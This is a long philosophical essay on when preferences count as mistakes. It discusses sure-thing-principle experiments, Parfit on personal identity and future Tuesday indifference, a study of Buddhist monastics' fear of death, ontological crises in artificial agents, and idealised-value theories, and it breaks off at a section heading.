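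Herweg and colleagues' main results come from 237 subjects in Bonn, each tested on four axioms, which makes 948 cases. The subject never broke the axiom in 59% of these cases, and her behaviour was hard to interpret in about 16%, which leaves 240 clear violations. They count a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up wanting the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up not wanting the axiom and kept breaking it. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For branch independence, the axiom closest to the sure-thing principle, 91% were intentional.

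Two findings help to explain the gap between the studies. In Bonn, only 40% of subjects wanted branch independence to determine their choices, compared with 82% in Ohio. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had wanted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 63% for branch independence. The display of the gambles made little difference. When 112 further subjects saw Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain lists of prizes and probabilities, 87% of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional.

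Much of the disagreement, then, is about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people do when they discover that they have broken a rule they had chosen. This leaves out people who never wanted the rule, which makes violations look more like mistakes. Herweg and colleagues include them, but people who turn down a rule may not have rejected it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, they may agree with it and expect to follow it without help. They may also just like to make their own choices. If such a person then breaks the rule by accident and is too tired to change anything at the end of a 90-minute session, Herweg and colleagues will record an intentional violation.

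They are aware of the problem and reply that subjects who broke an axiom intentionally had often changed their minds about it. In 49 of the 167 intentional cases (29%), the subject had wanted the axiom at the start and gave it up. These cases are the study's best evidence that people can consider a rule alongside their own choices and side with their choices. The other 118 cases are much weaker evidence.

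The experiments also differed in what they asked people. Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, explained how a principle applies to two particular choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether they liked a rule in general, before they had seen any case in which it might be unwelcome. General rules often sound better than some of their consequences, so reflective equilibrium requires people to consider both, which someone who has looked only at the coloured circles has not yet done.

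### Revision as evidence of a mistake

Most of this work draws on a test that the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010. Under this test, behavior is rational for a person if she does not want to change it when someone shows her an analysis of it. Savage's lunchtime preferences were therefore irrational for him, but the same preferences are rational for someone who hears the argument and keeps them.

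The test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to overrule the agent about what she wants. But Humphrey and Kruse's results raise a serious problem for it. More than half of the people who read an argument for the sure-thing principle changed their choices, and so did more than a third of those who read an argument against it. If changing one's mind after an argument shows that the earlier preference was a mistake, then the experiment exposed mistakes on both sides, and Savage might have discovered a new mistake of his own if he had talked to Allais again. Keeping a preference doesn't prove that it was right either, since people may keep it because they didn't follow the argument or couldn't be bothered to change.

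A revised preference is better evidence that the original was a mistake when the person has heard the case for both preferences, does not change back when she sees the gambles described in the original way, and can say what she had overlooked. Savage met these conditions fairly well. He knew Allais's argument, he continued to prefer gamble 3 although he still felt drawn to gamble 4, and he could point to the parallel between the two choices, which he had not noticed at lunch. None of the experiments followed people long enough to find out how many would meet the conditions as well as he did.

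An agent with Savage's first preferences is open to the charge of incoherence only to the extent that she accepts the sure-thing principle. If she accepts it, her preferences conflict by her own standards, and she has a reason to give one of them up, though not yet a reason to give up the preference for gamble 4 in particular. If she understands the principle and rejects it, she disagrees with Savage, but he has not shown that she contradicts herself. Before she decides, she can look at the choice both as Allais described it and as Savage did. If she still wants gamble 1 and gamble 4, she loses nothing she values by acting on those preferences once, and if a dealer later offers to change her gamble back for a fee, she can refuse.

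## Personal identity and the fear of death: a preference that rests on a belief

Savage understood the facts when he answered Allais at lunch. But many preferences depend on beliefs about the world, and an argument can threaten them by showing that those beliefs are false. The wish to eat bread, for example, depends on the belief that bread is nourishing. In Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) argued that something similar is true of people's concern for their own survival. He thought that most people have a false belief about what their continued existence involves, and that some of their fear of death may depend on it.

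### Teletransportation and division

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), a later and shorter statement of the argument, begins with an imaginary machine that records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body. It then sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button and is exactly like the traveller. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast journey, while others think he has died and a replica has taken his place.

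Later in the book, the traveller uses a new version of the machine, which copies him without destroying him but damages his heart. He has a few days to live. He can talk by video to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and finish his book. They are now two people, so the replica cannot be him. Parfit thinks the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most of us would think them almost as bad as ordinary death.

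To explain why, Parfit considers a range of operations in which surgeons replace some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates, all at once. If they replace none, the patient survives. If they replace them all, the operation amounts to teletransportation, which we can assume would produce a mere replica. If there is always a yes-or-no answer about whether the patient survives, then somewhere in between, a few extra cells must determine whether he or someone else wakes up. Nobody could ever find that borderline, because whoever woke up would believe he was the patient. Parfit finds it hard to believe that such a borderline exists unless each person has something like an indivisible soul, and he sees no good evidence for souls.

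Parfit concludes that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Being the same person over time just consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity, or both. Psychological continuity is a chain of connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He calls this view Reductionism. People still exist on this view, just as a copse exists when several trees grow together on a hill. But someone who already knows about the trees learns nothing more about the hill when she hears that it has a copse. In the same way, someone who knows exactly which cells the surgeons will replace already knows what will happen. If she then asks whether the patient will survive, she is only asking how to describe it.

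Parfit's other main example is division. People have survived the loss of half their brain. Suppose that either half of a man's brain could support his whole mental life, and that surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a body just like his own. He survives. Now suppose they transplant both halves, each into such a body. Two people wake up, each related to him just as the single survivor was. He cannot be both people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. But it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could turn survival into death. Parfit (1993) sums up the argument in two premises. One person can't be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival can hold between one person and two. It follows that identity is not what matters in survival.

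### The step from facts to concern

Reductionism is a claim about facts, and it does not by itself tell anyone what to care about. To get to a conclusion about that, Parfit adds a premise:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance.
3. So personal identity cannot be important. Only the facts it consists in can be.

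Premise 2 is the step from what is the case to what is worth caring about. Parfit's reason for it is that identity adds nothing to what happens except a way of describing it. If he is right, someone who cares whether the patient survives, but who wouldn't care about the replaced cells in themselves, cares about which word applies.

The argument from division contains a similar step. The man's relation to one of the survivors is the same in itself whether or not there is another survivor, and Parfit infers that it must matter about as much in either case. Someone could accept every fact about the operation and still reject this inference, because people sometimes care whether a thing is the only one of its kind. Parfit grants that being the only survivor may matter a little, since two survivors would want to write the same book and live with the same woman, but he denies that this could make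 division nearly as bad as dying.

### What the argument did to Parfit

Parfit writes in *Reasons and Persons* that he found the conclusion liberating. When he believed that his existence was a deep fact, separate from physical and psychological continuity, his life seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs, and his death seemed less bad.

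Parfit also found a way to renew the effect. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he would think that after a certain time no experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones. He wrote that "in that redescription, my death seems to disappear."

This consolation is weaker than it looks. If Reductionism is true, both sentences describe the same fact, and one is just less upsetting. Savage had a similar problem when his preferences between the gambles depended on whether he used Allais's description or his own table. Parfit can say that the word "I" encourages a false belief and that his longer sentence avoids it. But the longer sentence also leaves out many true things that people mind about death, such as unfinished work and the loss of friends. A friend's death described in the same style would also seem to disappear, and few people would conclude that they had been wrong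 to grieve.

Parfit does not claim that his reaction proves anything, and he says that others may react differently. His own change was also incomplete. He expected that he would still be afraid to press the button, just as he is afraid when he looks down from a high window despite knowing he is safe. Thinking hard about the arguments could suppress his concern for his own future for a while, but it would soon return. He adds that evolution would have given people this concern whether or not it was justified. This is a simple debunking argument, an argument for distrusting a judgement because of how it was caused. Parfit concludes only that the concern's being universal is no evidence that it is justified, and he leaves open whether it is.

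### Whether the concern ever depended on the belief

A false belief discredits a preference only if the preference depends on it. In "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997), Mark Johnston denies that ordinary concern for oneself depends on any theory of the self. People may imagine that they have something like souls, but in his view their concern for their own future never needed that belief to justify it, so it doesn't lose its justification when the belief turns out to be false. Susan Wolf takes a related position in "Self-Interest and Interest in Selves" (1986). She thinks the reasons for caring about persons come from the lives they can lead, whatever persons consist in.

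Johnston also attacks premise 2. According to Parfit, Johnston thinks that a fact can matter because of a larger fact it helps make up. The beating of a heart may not matter in itself, but it can matter because it is part of what keeps someone alive, and being alive matters. Johnston adds that if everything is physical, premise 2 implies that nothing matters, because every fact consists in facts about particles, and no fact about particles matters in itself.

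Parfit replies that Premise 2 covers only a closer relation, where the higher-level fact is a matter of applying a concept. For example, someone who understood the word "person" and knew all the facts about a person's bodily and mental continuity could work out whether that person had survived. The premise does not cover pain, because understanding the word "pain" and knowing how every particle in a body is moving are not enough to work out whether the body's owner is in pain.

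The reply answers the charge of nihilism, but premise 2 is still doubtful in the cases it does cover. For example, if we know who said which words to whom, and what the law is, we can work out that two people are married. Yet it is natural to think that the words matter because they make a marriage, not the other way round. Parfit could say that what matters is the couple's commitment to each other and its effects on their lives. He may be right, but his answer depends on a judgement about marriage that the general principle does not supply.

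Parfit's evidence that people have the belief at all is how they react to the imaginary cases. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) summarises his view as three claims: most people have strong beliefs about their own identity, these beliefs are false, and giving them up might affect some of their emotions and moral principles. Someone who would pay a large extra fare to go to Mars by spaceship rather than use the machine presumably thinks that the machine would leave something out. We can ask her whether she would still pay if she were convinced that this thing never existed, so that the spaceship leaves it out too. If she would not, her preference depended on the belief. If she would, Johnston is right about her, and Parfit needs some other objection to what she wants.

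### Monks who deny the self

Parfit reported only on himself, but Buddhist teachers have held a similar view for many centuries. They deny that anyone has a self that lasts through life, and they teach that people who see this will fear death less and care more about others. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were either Christian or not religious. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

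They first asked 520 people how much they would resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). For five years ahead, all 60 monastics answered 0. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had a core self that never changes.

The researchers then gave nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, a list of 31 things that might frighten them about dying a year from now. Four of these concerned the annihilation of the self, for example "the loss and destruction of the self".

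Finally, 240 monastics, 240 Hindus and about 700 Americans imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They chose ten times between taking it and letting it go to a stranger with the same disease, as the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Resemblance to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
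|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (not religious) |
| Scholars' ideal | not reported | 1.53 | 2.23 | not reported |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, yet they feared its destruction most and were the least willing to give up the medicine. The researchers had predicted the reverse. The monastics' greater fear was limited to self-annihilation. Across the whole list of fears, which also included the effects on one's family and punishment after death, they scored about the same as most other groups.

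Nichols and colleagues think the monastics may not really believe the doctrine, although 95% of them said they reassure themselves about death with the thought that no self stays the same over time. But 67% of the Hindus said the same, even though they mostly believed in an unchanging core self. Agreeing with that statement is therefore weak evidence that someone relies on the doctrine.

Nichols and colleagues base their own explanation on memory. When people remember a first kiss, it seems to them that they were there, however much they have changed since. The researchers suggest that no amount of doctrine removes this sense of being the same person. They quote the autobiography of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan Buddhist, who describes his overwhelming grief when he found his mother's bones. But the doctrine may remove the belief that the self goes on into another life, and death would then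 threaten the only self the monastics still feel they have. This conjecture has to fit with another result, that the monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. They may think that someone will be reborn but that it will not be them.

Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an innate belief, which only long meditation can remove. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators, so it does not settle whether long meditation reduces the fear of death.

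The choices about the medicine have other possible explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than the others about what they would do, or they may have thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's. The study also compared groups at one time rather than following people as they learned the doctrine, so it cannot show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues report in a related paper that a Buddhist upbringing often affects attitudes to the self and death, though not always as expected. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check.

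Even so, the results count against a simple version of Parfit's hope, in which people learn that there is no deep self and then fear death less. The results also fit his more cautious remark that people who accept Reductionism may go on feeling, at some level, as if it were false. They do not settle his dispute with Johnston over whether the concern is justified. A fear may outlast a belief because it never depended on it, or because the person has not fully given the belief up. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these explanations with a questionnaire.

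### When the object of a preference does not exist

The least controversial reason to call a preference mistaken is that it rests on a false belief. Even Hume, who held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, allowed that we may call a hope or fear unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist. This criticism doesn't require telling the agent what to want, unlike the claim that some preferences are irrational whatever the facts, which the next section examines.

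But an agent can learn that the belief was false without learning what to want instead. Someone who learns that a loaf will not nourish her can look for other food, because she knows what she wanted the loaf for. The task is harder for a reader of Parfit who cared about her future because she thought a deep fact would make it hers, and who now accepts that there is no such fact. She might conclude that psychological continuity deserves the concern she used to give to the deep fact. Or she might conclude that she has no special reason to care about her future at all, and that ordinary survival is as bad as she used to think teletransportation was. Parfit considers both positions in *Reasons and Persons* and admits that he knows of no argument that refutes either.

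In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc looks for a general method of making such revisions. He considers an artificial agent with a model of the world and a utility function that assigns a value to each state in the model. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the utility function may no longer apply to anything. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent has this problem if its new physics contains no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists.

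His method translates the old values. For each new state $s$, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state $t$, and the value of the new state is the average of the old values weighted by these probabilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find the map, a program also needs a second map, from old states to new ones, and it tries to make each model a good substitute for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. The program adjusts the two maps until it can't reduce the total mismatch any further.

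De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best maps from ten runs of the program gave this translation:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value |
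|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to be in the third of the four places, the fourth of the five places would now be worth 1 to it and the middle one about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The example is also easy. As *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out, writers on this subject usually choose cases where it is fairly obvious what people would want. Applied to Parfit's reader, the method would probably transfer the value of survival to psychological continuity, because a future with continuity corresponds to a future in which, on her old view, she survived. But it would do this whatever she had cared about, because it matches states by how they follow one another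 and what the agent would observe, and the deep fact made no difference to either. A reader who insists that she valued only the deep fact would say that the method had given her a new preference instead of translating her old one.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a method that takes more account of what the agent cared about. The designer describes the things that matter, and the agent searches its learned model for whatever fits the description. If Parfit's reader had cared about an indivisible soul, she would find nothing in her new model that fits, though she would find someone if she had cared about whoever will remember today. But most people have never had to choose between these descriptions, and their concern for themselves may not determine which one is right.

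### Ontological crises in people

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies de Blanc's idea to people. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and the new model lists only particles. Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Their everyday picture of the world divides it into the self, other people and lifeless matter. Selfishness means treating the item marked "self" differently, but physics contains no such item. People avoid the crash because they keep the old picture and use physics only for particular purposes. He doubts that this would still work if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds.

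One reader of the post said that learning apples are made of atoms had never stopped him eating them. Another thought it much harder to cope with learning that something is not real than with learning that it is not fundamental. This distinction helps with Parfit's case because Reductionists believe that persons are real but not fundamental, and that the deep fact is not real. If a woman wants to see her children grow up, Reductionism leaves what she wants in place, but if she wants her soul to be there when they do, she wants something that nobody has ever had, if Parfit is right.

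LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as an example. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, because a world with no gods still contains the self, other people and matter. But even a small change in someone's picture of the world can greatly change what she has to live for. A believer who did everything to please God would lose her reason for most of her plans.

Wei Dai also suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values into a physicist's model, in which case nihilism would be a reasonable response. A commenter replied that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none. If so, a person can choose among them as she would in any search for reflective equilibrium.

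In ordinary life she can put this off, because she would nearly always make the same choices on Parfit's view as on the everyday view. Parfit describes an exception. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill her, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They can do this in a hundred small operations, or remove the whole brain first and then insert all the duplicates. On one common view, the patient survives the series of operations, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the single operation. Parfit thinks the order of the removals and insertions cannot matter.

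Suppose that 5% of patients die during the series and 1% during the single operation. If she is sure that Parfit is right, she should choose the single operation. But suppose she is only 90% sure, and the single operation would be certain death if he is wrong. It then gives her a chance of $0.90 \times 0.99$, or about 89%, of keeping what matters in survival, while the series gives her 95% either way. Provided that survival is worth the same to her whether or not Parfit is right, she should choose the series unless she is more than about 96% confident in his conclusion. So her reluctance to have the single operation can be reasonable even though she finds his argument convincing. If she would be just as reluctant with no doubt left, and still could not say what the operation would take from her, her reluctance is like Parfit's fear at the high window, and she has good reason to overrule it.

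## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays: whether an ultimate preference can be mistaken

Parfit's arguments about survival challenge a belief, and when someone gives up that belief, her preference may change too. But an agent who is right about all the facts can still want, for its own sake, something that seems absurd. Hume held that no such preference is contrary to reason, but Parfit thought he could describe one that is.

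### What reason can criticise, according to Hume

In *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of his *Treatise*, Hume writes that it is not against reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He says the same of accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, and of preferring what one admits is the lesser of two goods for oneself.

Hume argues that a judgement is contrary to reason when it disagrees with what it represents. A passion, his word for both desires and emotions, doesn't represent anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and such a state can't be true or false. So a passion can't be contrary to reason.

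Hume lets people call a passion unreasonable when it is a hope or fear about something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases, he thinks the judgement is at fault, and the passion ends when the person gives up the judgement. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

The first step is the weak point. We also call a belief unreasonable when the believer has no evidence for it, even if it is true, or when it contradicts his other beliefs. If beliefs can have faults other than falsehood, perhaps desires can too. Savage thought something was wrong with preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although none of these preferences is false. Many followers of Hume therefore require an agent's preferences to be coherent. They keep his main claim, that nothing she ultimately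 wants is a mistake if her preferences are coherent and she has the facts right.

Hume also explains why people think otherwise. Some desires, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. On this account, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger seems irrational to us because he lacks calm desires that we have.

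### A man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Parfit's counterexample, in *Reasons and Persons*, is a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday itself, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he doesn't care about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

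In Parfit's example, the man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He has no strange theory of time, and he knows that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar that people invented. He has no other belief that might justify his attitude. In Parfit's words, "This indifference is a bare fact." Neither of Hume's two exceptions applies, yet Parfit thinks the man is plainly irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason except that it will come on a Tuesday.

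The philosopher Richard Chappell, in a blog post called *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), says that the fault is arbitrariness. An arbitrary policy is often a sensible way to pursue an ordinary aim. A donor who cannot help everyone, for example, may decide to help only people within a mile of her house, because she has to draw a line somewhere. But Parfit also describes a man whose aim is itself arbitrary, because he has no concern at all for anyone more than a mile away. A commenter on Chappell's post calls him just as crazy as the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

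A follower of Hume could reply that every ultimate preference is arbitrary in this sense, because reasons run out somewhere. Someone who prefers chocolate to strawberry can't give a further reason. But she cares about taste, and the two taste different. The man cares how pain feels on every day except Tuesday, even though it feels the same on Tuesdays. This makes the charge of arbitrariness more convincing, but also makes it look like a charge of incoherence, which a modern follower of Hume can accept. To refute Hume, Parfit needs an example of a man whose preferences are coherent but still mistaken.

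Parfit's inference from the case goes roughly like this:

1. The man's preference for agony on Tuesday is irrational.
2. He has no relevant false beliefs, chooses effective means, and is not incoherent.
3. If all reasons came from what agents want, an ultimate preference could be irrational only because of a fault of one of those kinds.
4. So some reasons do not come from what agents want.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit makes a similar argument that does not involve days of the week. His premise is that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. If reasons depended on what people want now, or would want now after careful thought, then someone who thought carefully and still did not care about her future agony would have no reason to avoid it. She will hate the agony when it comes, but if only present desires count, that later desire gives her no reason now. Parfit concludes that reasons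 do not depend on such present desires.

In Parfit's view, facts provide reasons. Parfit (2001) gives the example of someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The belief explains why he jumps, but he has no good reason to. If the canal is frozen, he has a good reason not to jump, even if he hasn't noticed the ice. A follower of Hume can agree with this, since the man presumably wants to avoid breaking his legs. Parfit and the follower of Hume disagree only about someone who would not care about breaking his legs even if he knew about the ice.

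### Street's reply

Sharon Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own evaluative attitudes, replied to Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks the man seems mistaken only because Parfit has not fully described him, and that if he were described fully and coherently, he would be very strange but not mistaken.

Chappell discusses Street's reply in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On the first of Street's two readings, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. Street points out that the earlier and later stages of his life then work against each other. He would pay on Monday to move a mild Wednesday operation to Tuesday, when it will be agony, and pay again on Tuesday morning to move it back. If this is why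 he seems irrational, a follower of Hume can recognise his fault, and premise 2 is false.

If his indifference continues throughout Tuesday, the conflict disappears, but Premise 1 is then false. If he feels the sensation and does not mind it at all, it is doubtful that he suffers, and anyone might sensibly schedule an operation for a day when it would not bother her.

Chappell argues for a third reading that seems to avoid both problems. Suppose the man suffers on Tuesdays like anyone else, and prefers less Tuesday pain to more when nothing else is at stake. But he will not accept even the mildest pain on another day to avoid any amount of pain on a Tuesday. In the middle of the operation he would take a free painkiller, but he refuses one that would give him a slight headache on Wednesday. He is not quite indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, but he still prefers great suffering on a Tuesday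 to mild pain on any other day, as Parfit requires. His preferences do not conflict, and they stay the same when Tuesday comes. His refusal is also psychologically possible, because people have refused relief from agony for the sake of a religion or a friend, as he does to avoid a headache on Wednesday.

Street would have to say that a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays makes no mistake. She could add that nobody has ever met anyone like him. If a real patient talked like this, we would suspect that he was confused or did not believe that Tuesday would come, and it is hard to ignore that suspicion when judging an imaginary case. Hume's calm desires offer another explanation of our reaction.

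Parfit's argument therefore resembles Moore's argument about the pencil. Parfit is more certain that the man is mistaken than he is of any theory that implies otherwise. Street gives us good reason to be less sure than we were at first, since some of our initial confidence probably came from imagining a man in conflict with himself. But the third man still seems to be missing something, because he knows exactly how bad the agony will be and lets it happen to avoid a headache.

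Street's view implies that a coherent person who did not care about any of her future agony would have no reason to move away from an approaching fire. Parfit's view requires truths about reasons that hold whatever anyone wants, and he has to explain how people could discover them. The example does not settle which problem is worse. Parfit cannot point to any ordinary fact that the third man has overlooked, so even if Parfit is right, he has no argument that is certain to persuade the man.

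### Reasons within an agent's reach

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that someone has a reason to do something only if she could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from the desires, loyalties and projects she already has. He called such reasons internal, and doubted that there are any external reasons, which would apply to her even if no sound deliberation from her present motives could lead her to the action.

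Williams thinks an agent can want to do something without having a reason to do it. His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the tonic with petrol that he thinks is gin. The man has no reason to drink it, because his desire depends on a false belief that sound deliberation would correct. Deliberation can also include imagining an outcome more vividly or noticing that two aims conflict. Williams's example of a supposed external reason is Owen Wingrave, a young man who hates everything about military life but whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors did. Williams thinks the family can call Owen ungrateful or wish that he were different, but if no part of his character would respond to the supposed reason, saying that he has one adds only bluster.

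The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has more to reason from than Owen, because he already cares about future pain on the other six days, and about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday comes. If he asks himself why he dislikes pain, he may answer that it is because of how it feels, notice that it will feel the same on Tuesday, and begin to care. Savage's table worked the same way, starting from a preference Savage already had. But if the man deliberates as well as anyone could and is still indifferent, Williams must say that he has no reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday.

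Other philosophers have tried to specify the deliberation. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant information. Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that an agent's reasons for action depend on what a fully informed and coherent version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Smith thinks coherence includes a kind of unity, so an agent improves her desires by replacing a scattered collection with a general desire that explains them. "Avoid pain" is simpler than "avoid pain, except on Tuesdays", so Smith can say that the man's idealised self would drop the exception. He also expects fully rational agents to end up agreeing about what there is reason to do.

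These tests explain how an ultimate preference can be mistaken without appealing to reasons independent of what people want. The patient who fears an operation might not fear it if she were fully informed. But the tests are less helpful than they look, because it is unclear which idealised self to consult and why anyone should obey her.

### Which idealised self, and why listen to her

Someone comparing two lives with full information would have to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that one mind may be unable to hold all of this knowledge at once. For instance, part of what it is like to live in a secluded religious community may be never having known anything else. Someone who has lived in a city could not learn what that is like unless she forgot the city, and then she could not compare the two lives. Experiencing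 the lives one after another does not help if the order affects which one she prefers at the end.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends the worry from lives to values. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. Egoism is right for him if his idealised self has read the novel, and altruism is right if not. He would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and enlightenment afterwards, and he could not find out which description is correct by learning more about the novel.

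The idealised self may also be very different from the actual person. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), argued that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that her new preferences might not bear on what is good for her as she is. Carlsmith illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and he can't explain why in terms that Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

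A moral realist can listen to better-informed people simply because they are more likely to be right. David Enoch pointed out in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that people who think an agent's attitudes create her reasons can't give this explanation, because they think there is no independent truth for her better-informed, idealised self to be right about. They might reply that the agent herself chooses the procedure for idealising her attitudes. But Carlsmith notes that she may be torn about which procedure to choose, or may choose badly. If only her idealised choice of procedure counts, she needs another procedure for making that choice, and the problem returns. The resulting self's approval of how it came about doesn't help, since successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

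The same difficulty affects Smith's requirement of unity. Scientists have reason to prefer simpler theories if the truth tends to be simple. But if there is no truth about what to want, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can ask why the simplicity of his desires should matter more than the exception he cares about.

Carlsmith concludes that idealisation does not supply a standard with authority over the agent. She can make mistakes about how to get what she already values, and she can choose how far to trust various processes of reflection. He allows that many of these processes might agree on some points, and that she could sensibly give weight to their agreement. A real person who found herself not caring about pain next Tuesday would have good grounds to distrust her indifference if nearly every way of thinking harder about it made her care, even before philosophers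 agreed on what makes a preference mistaken. This would not help with the third man, because no amount of reflection would change what he wants.

### The patient who hopes the worst is over

Parfit's verdict on the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is attractive partly because of the idea that the date of a pain does not matter in itself. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984) discusses the self-interest theory, which applies this idea to the future. On this theory, each person should give equal weight to all the parts of her future, and should not postpone a pain if that would make it much worse. But if timing never matters in itself, a preference that most people have is also open to criticism.

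In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital. The surgery he needs is safe but very painful, he cannot have an anaesthetic, and a drug makes patients forget the operation afterwards. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, and she goes to find out which. Parfit says that in the patient's place he would strongly prefer to have had the ten-hour operation, and he expects most people would agree.

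Philosophers call this future bias, the preference for pains to be past and pleasures to be future. The patient hopes that his life contains nine more hours of agony than it otherwise would, and his only justification is that the agony is over. Readers disagree about Parfit's verdict. Dougherty takes him to think that the preference is rationally permissible, while Greene, Latham and colleagues describe him as neutral.

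"Tuesday" is a name in a calendar, but whether a pain is past determines whether anyone can still prevent it and whether the patient still has to go through it. In "Thank Goodness That's Over" (1959), Arthur Prior observed that someone who says these words after an ordeal is not expressing pleasure that it ended on a certain date, since she could have known the date all along and is relieved only now. Defenders of future bias usually add that this relief is natural and widely shared, and that nothing is wrong with it.

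Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, replies that the explanation seems circular. Saying that it is better for a pain to be past because it would then be over and done with tells us only that it would be past. But it is hard to say what a deeper explanation would look like, and people who dislike pain have no deeper explanation for their dislike either.

### Two pills

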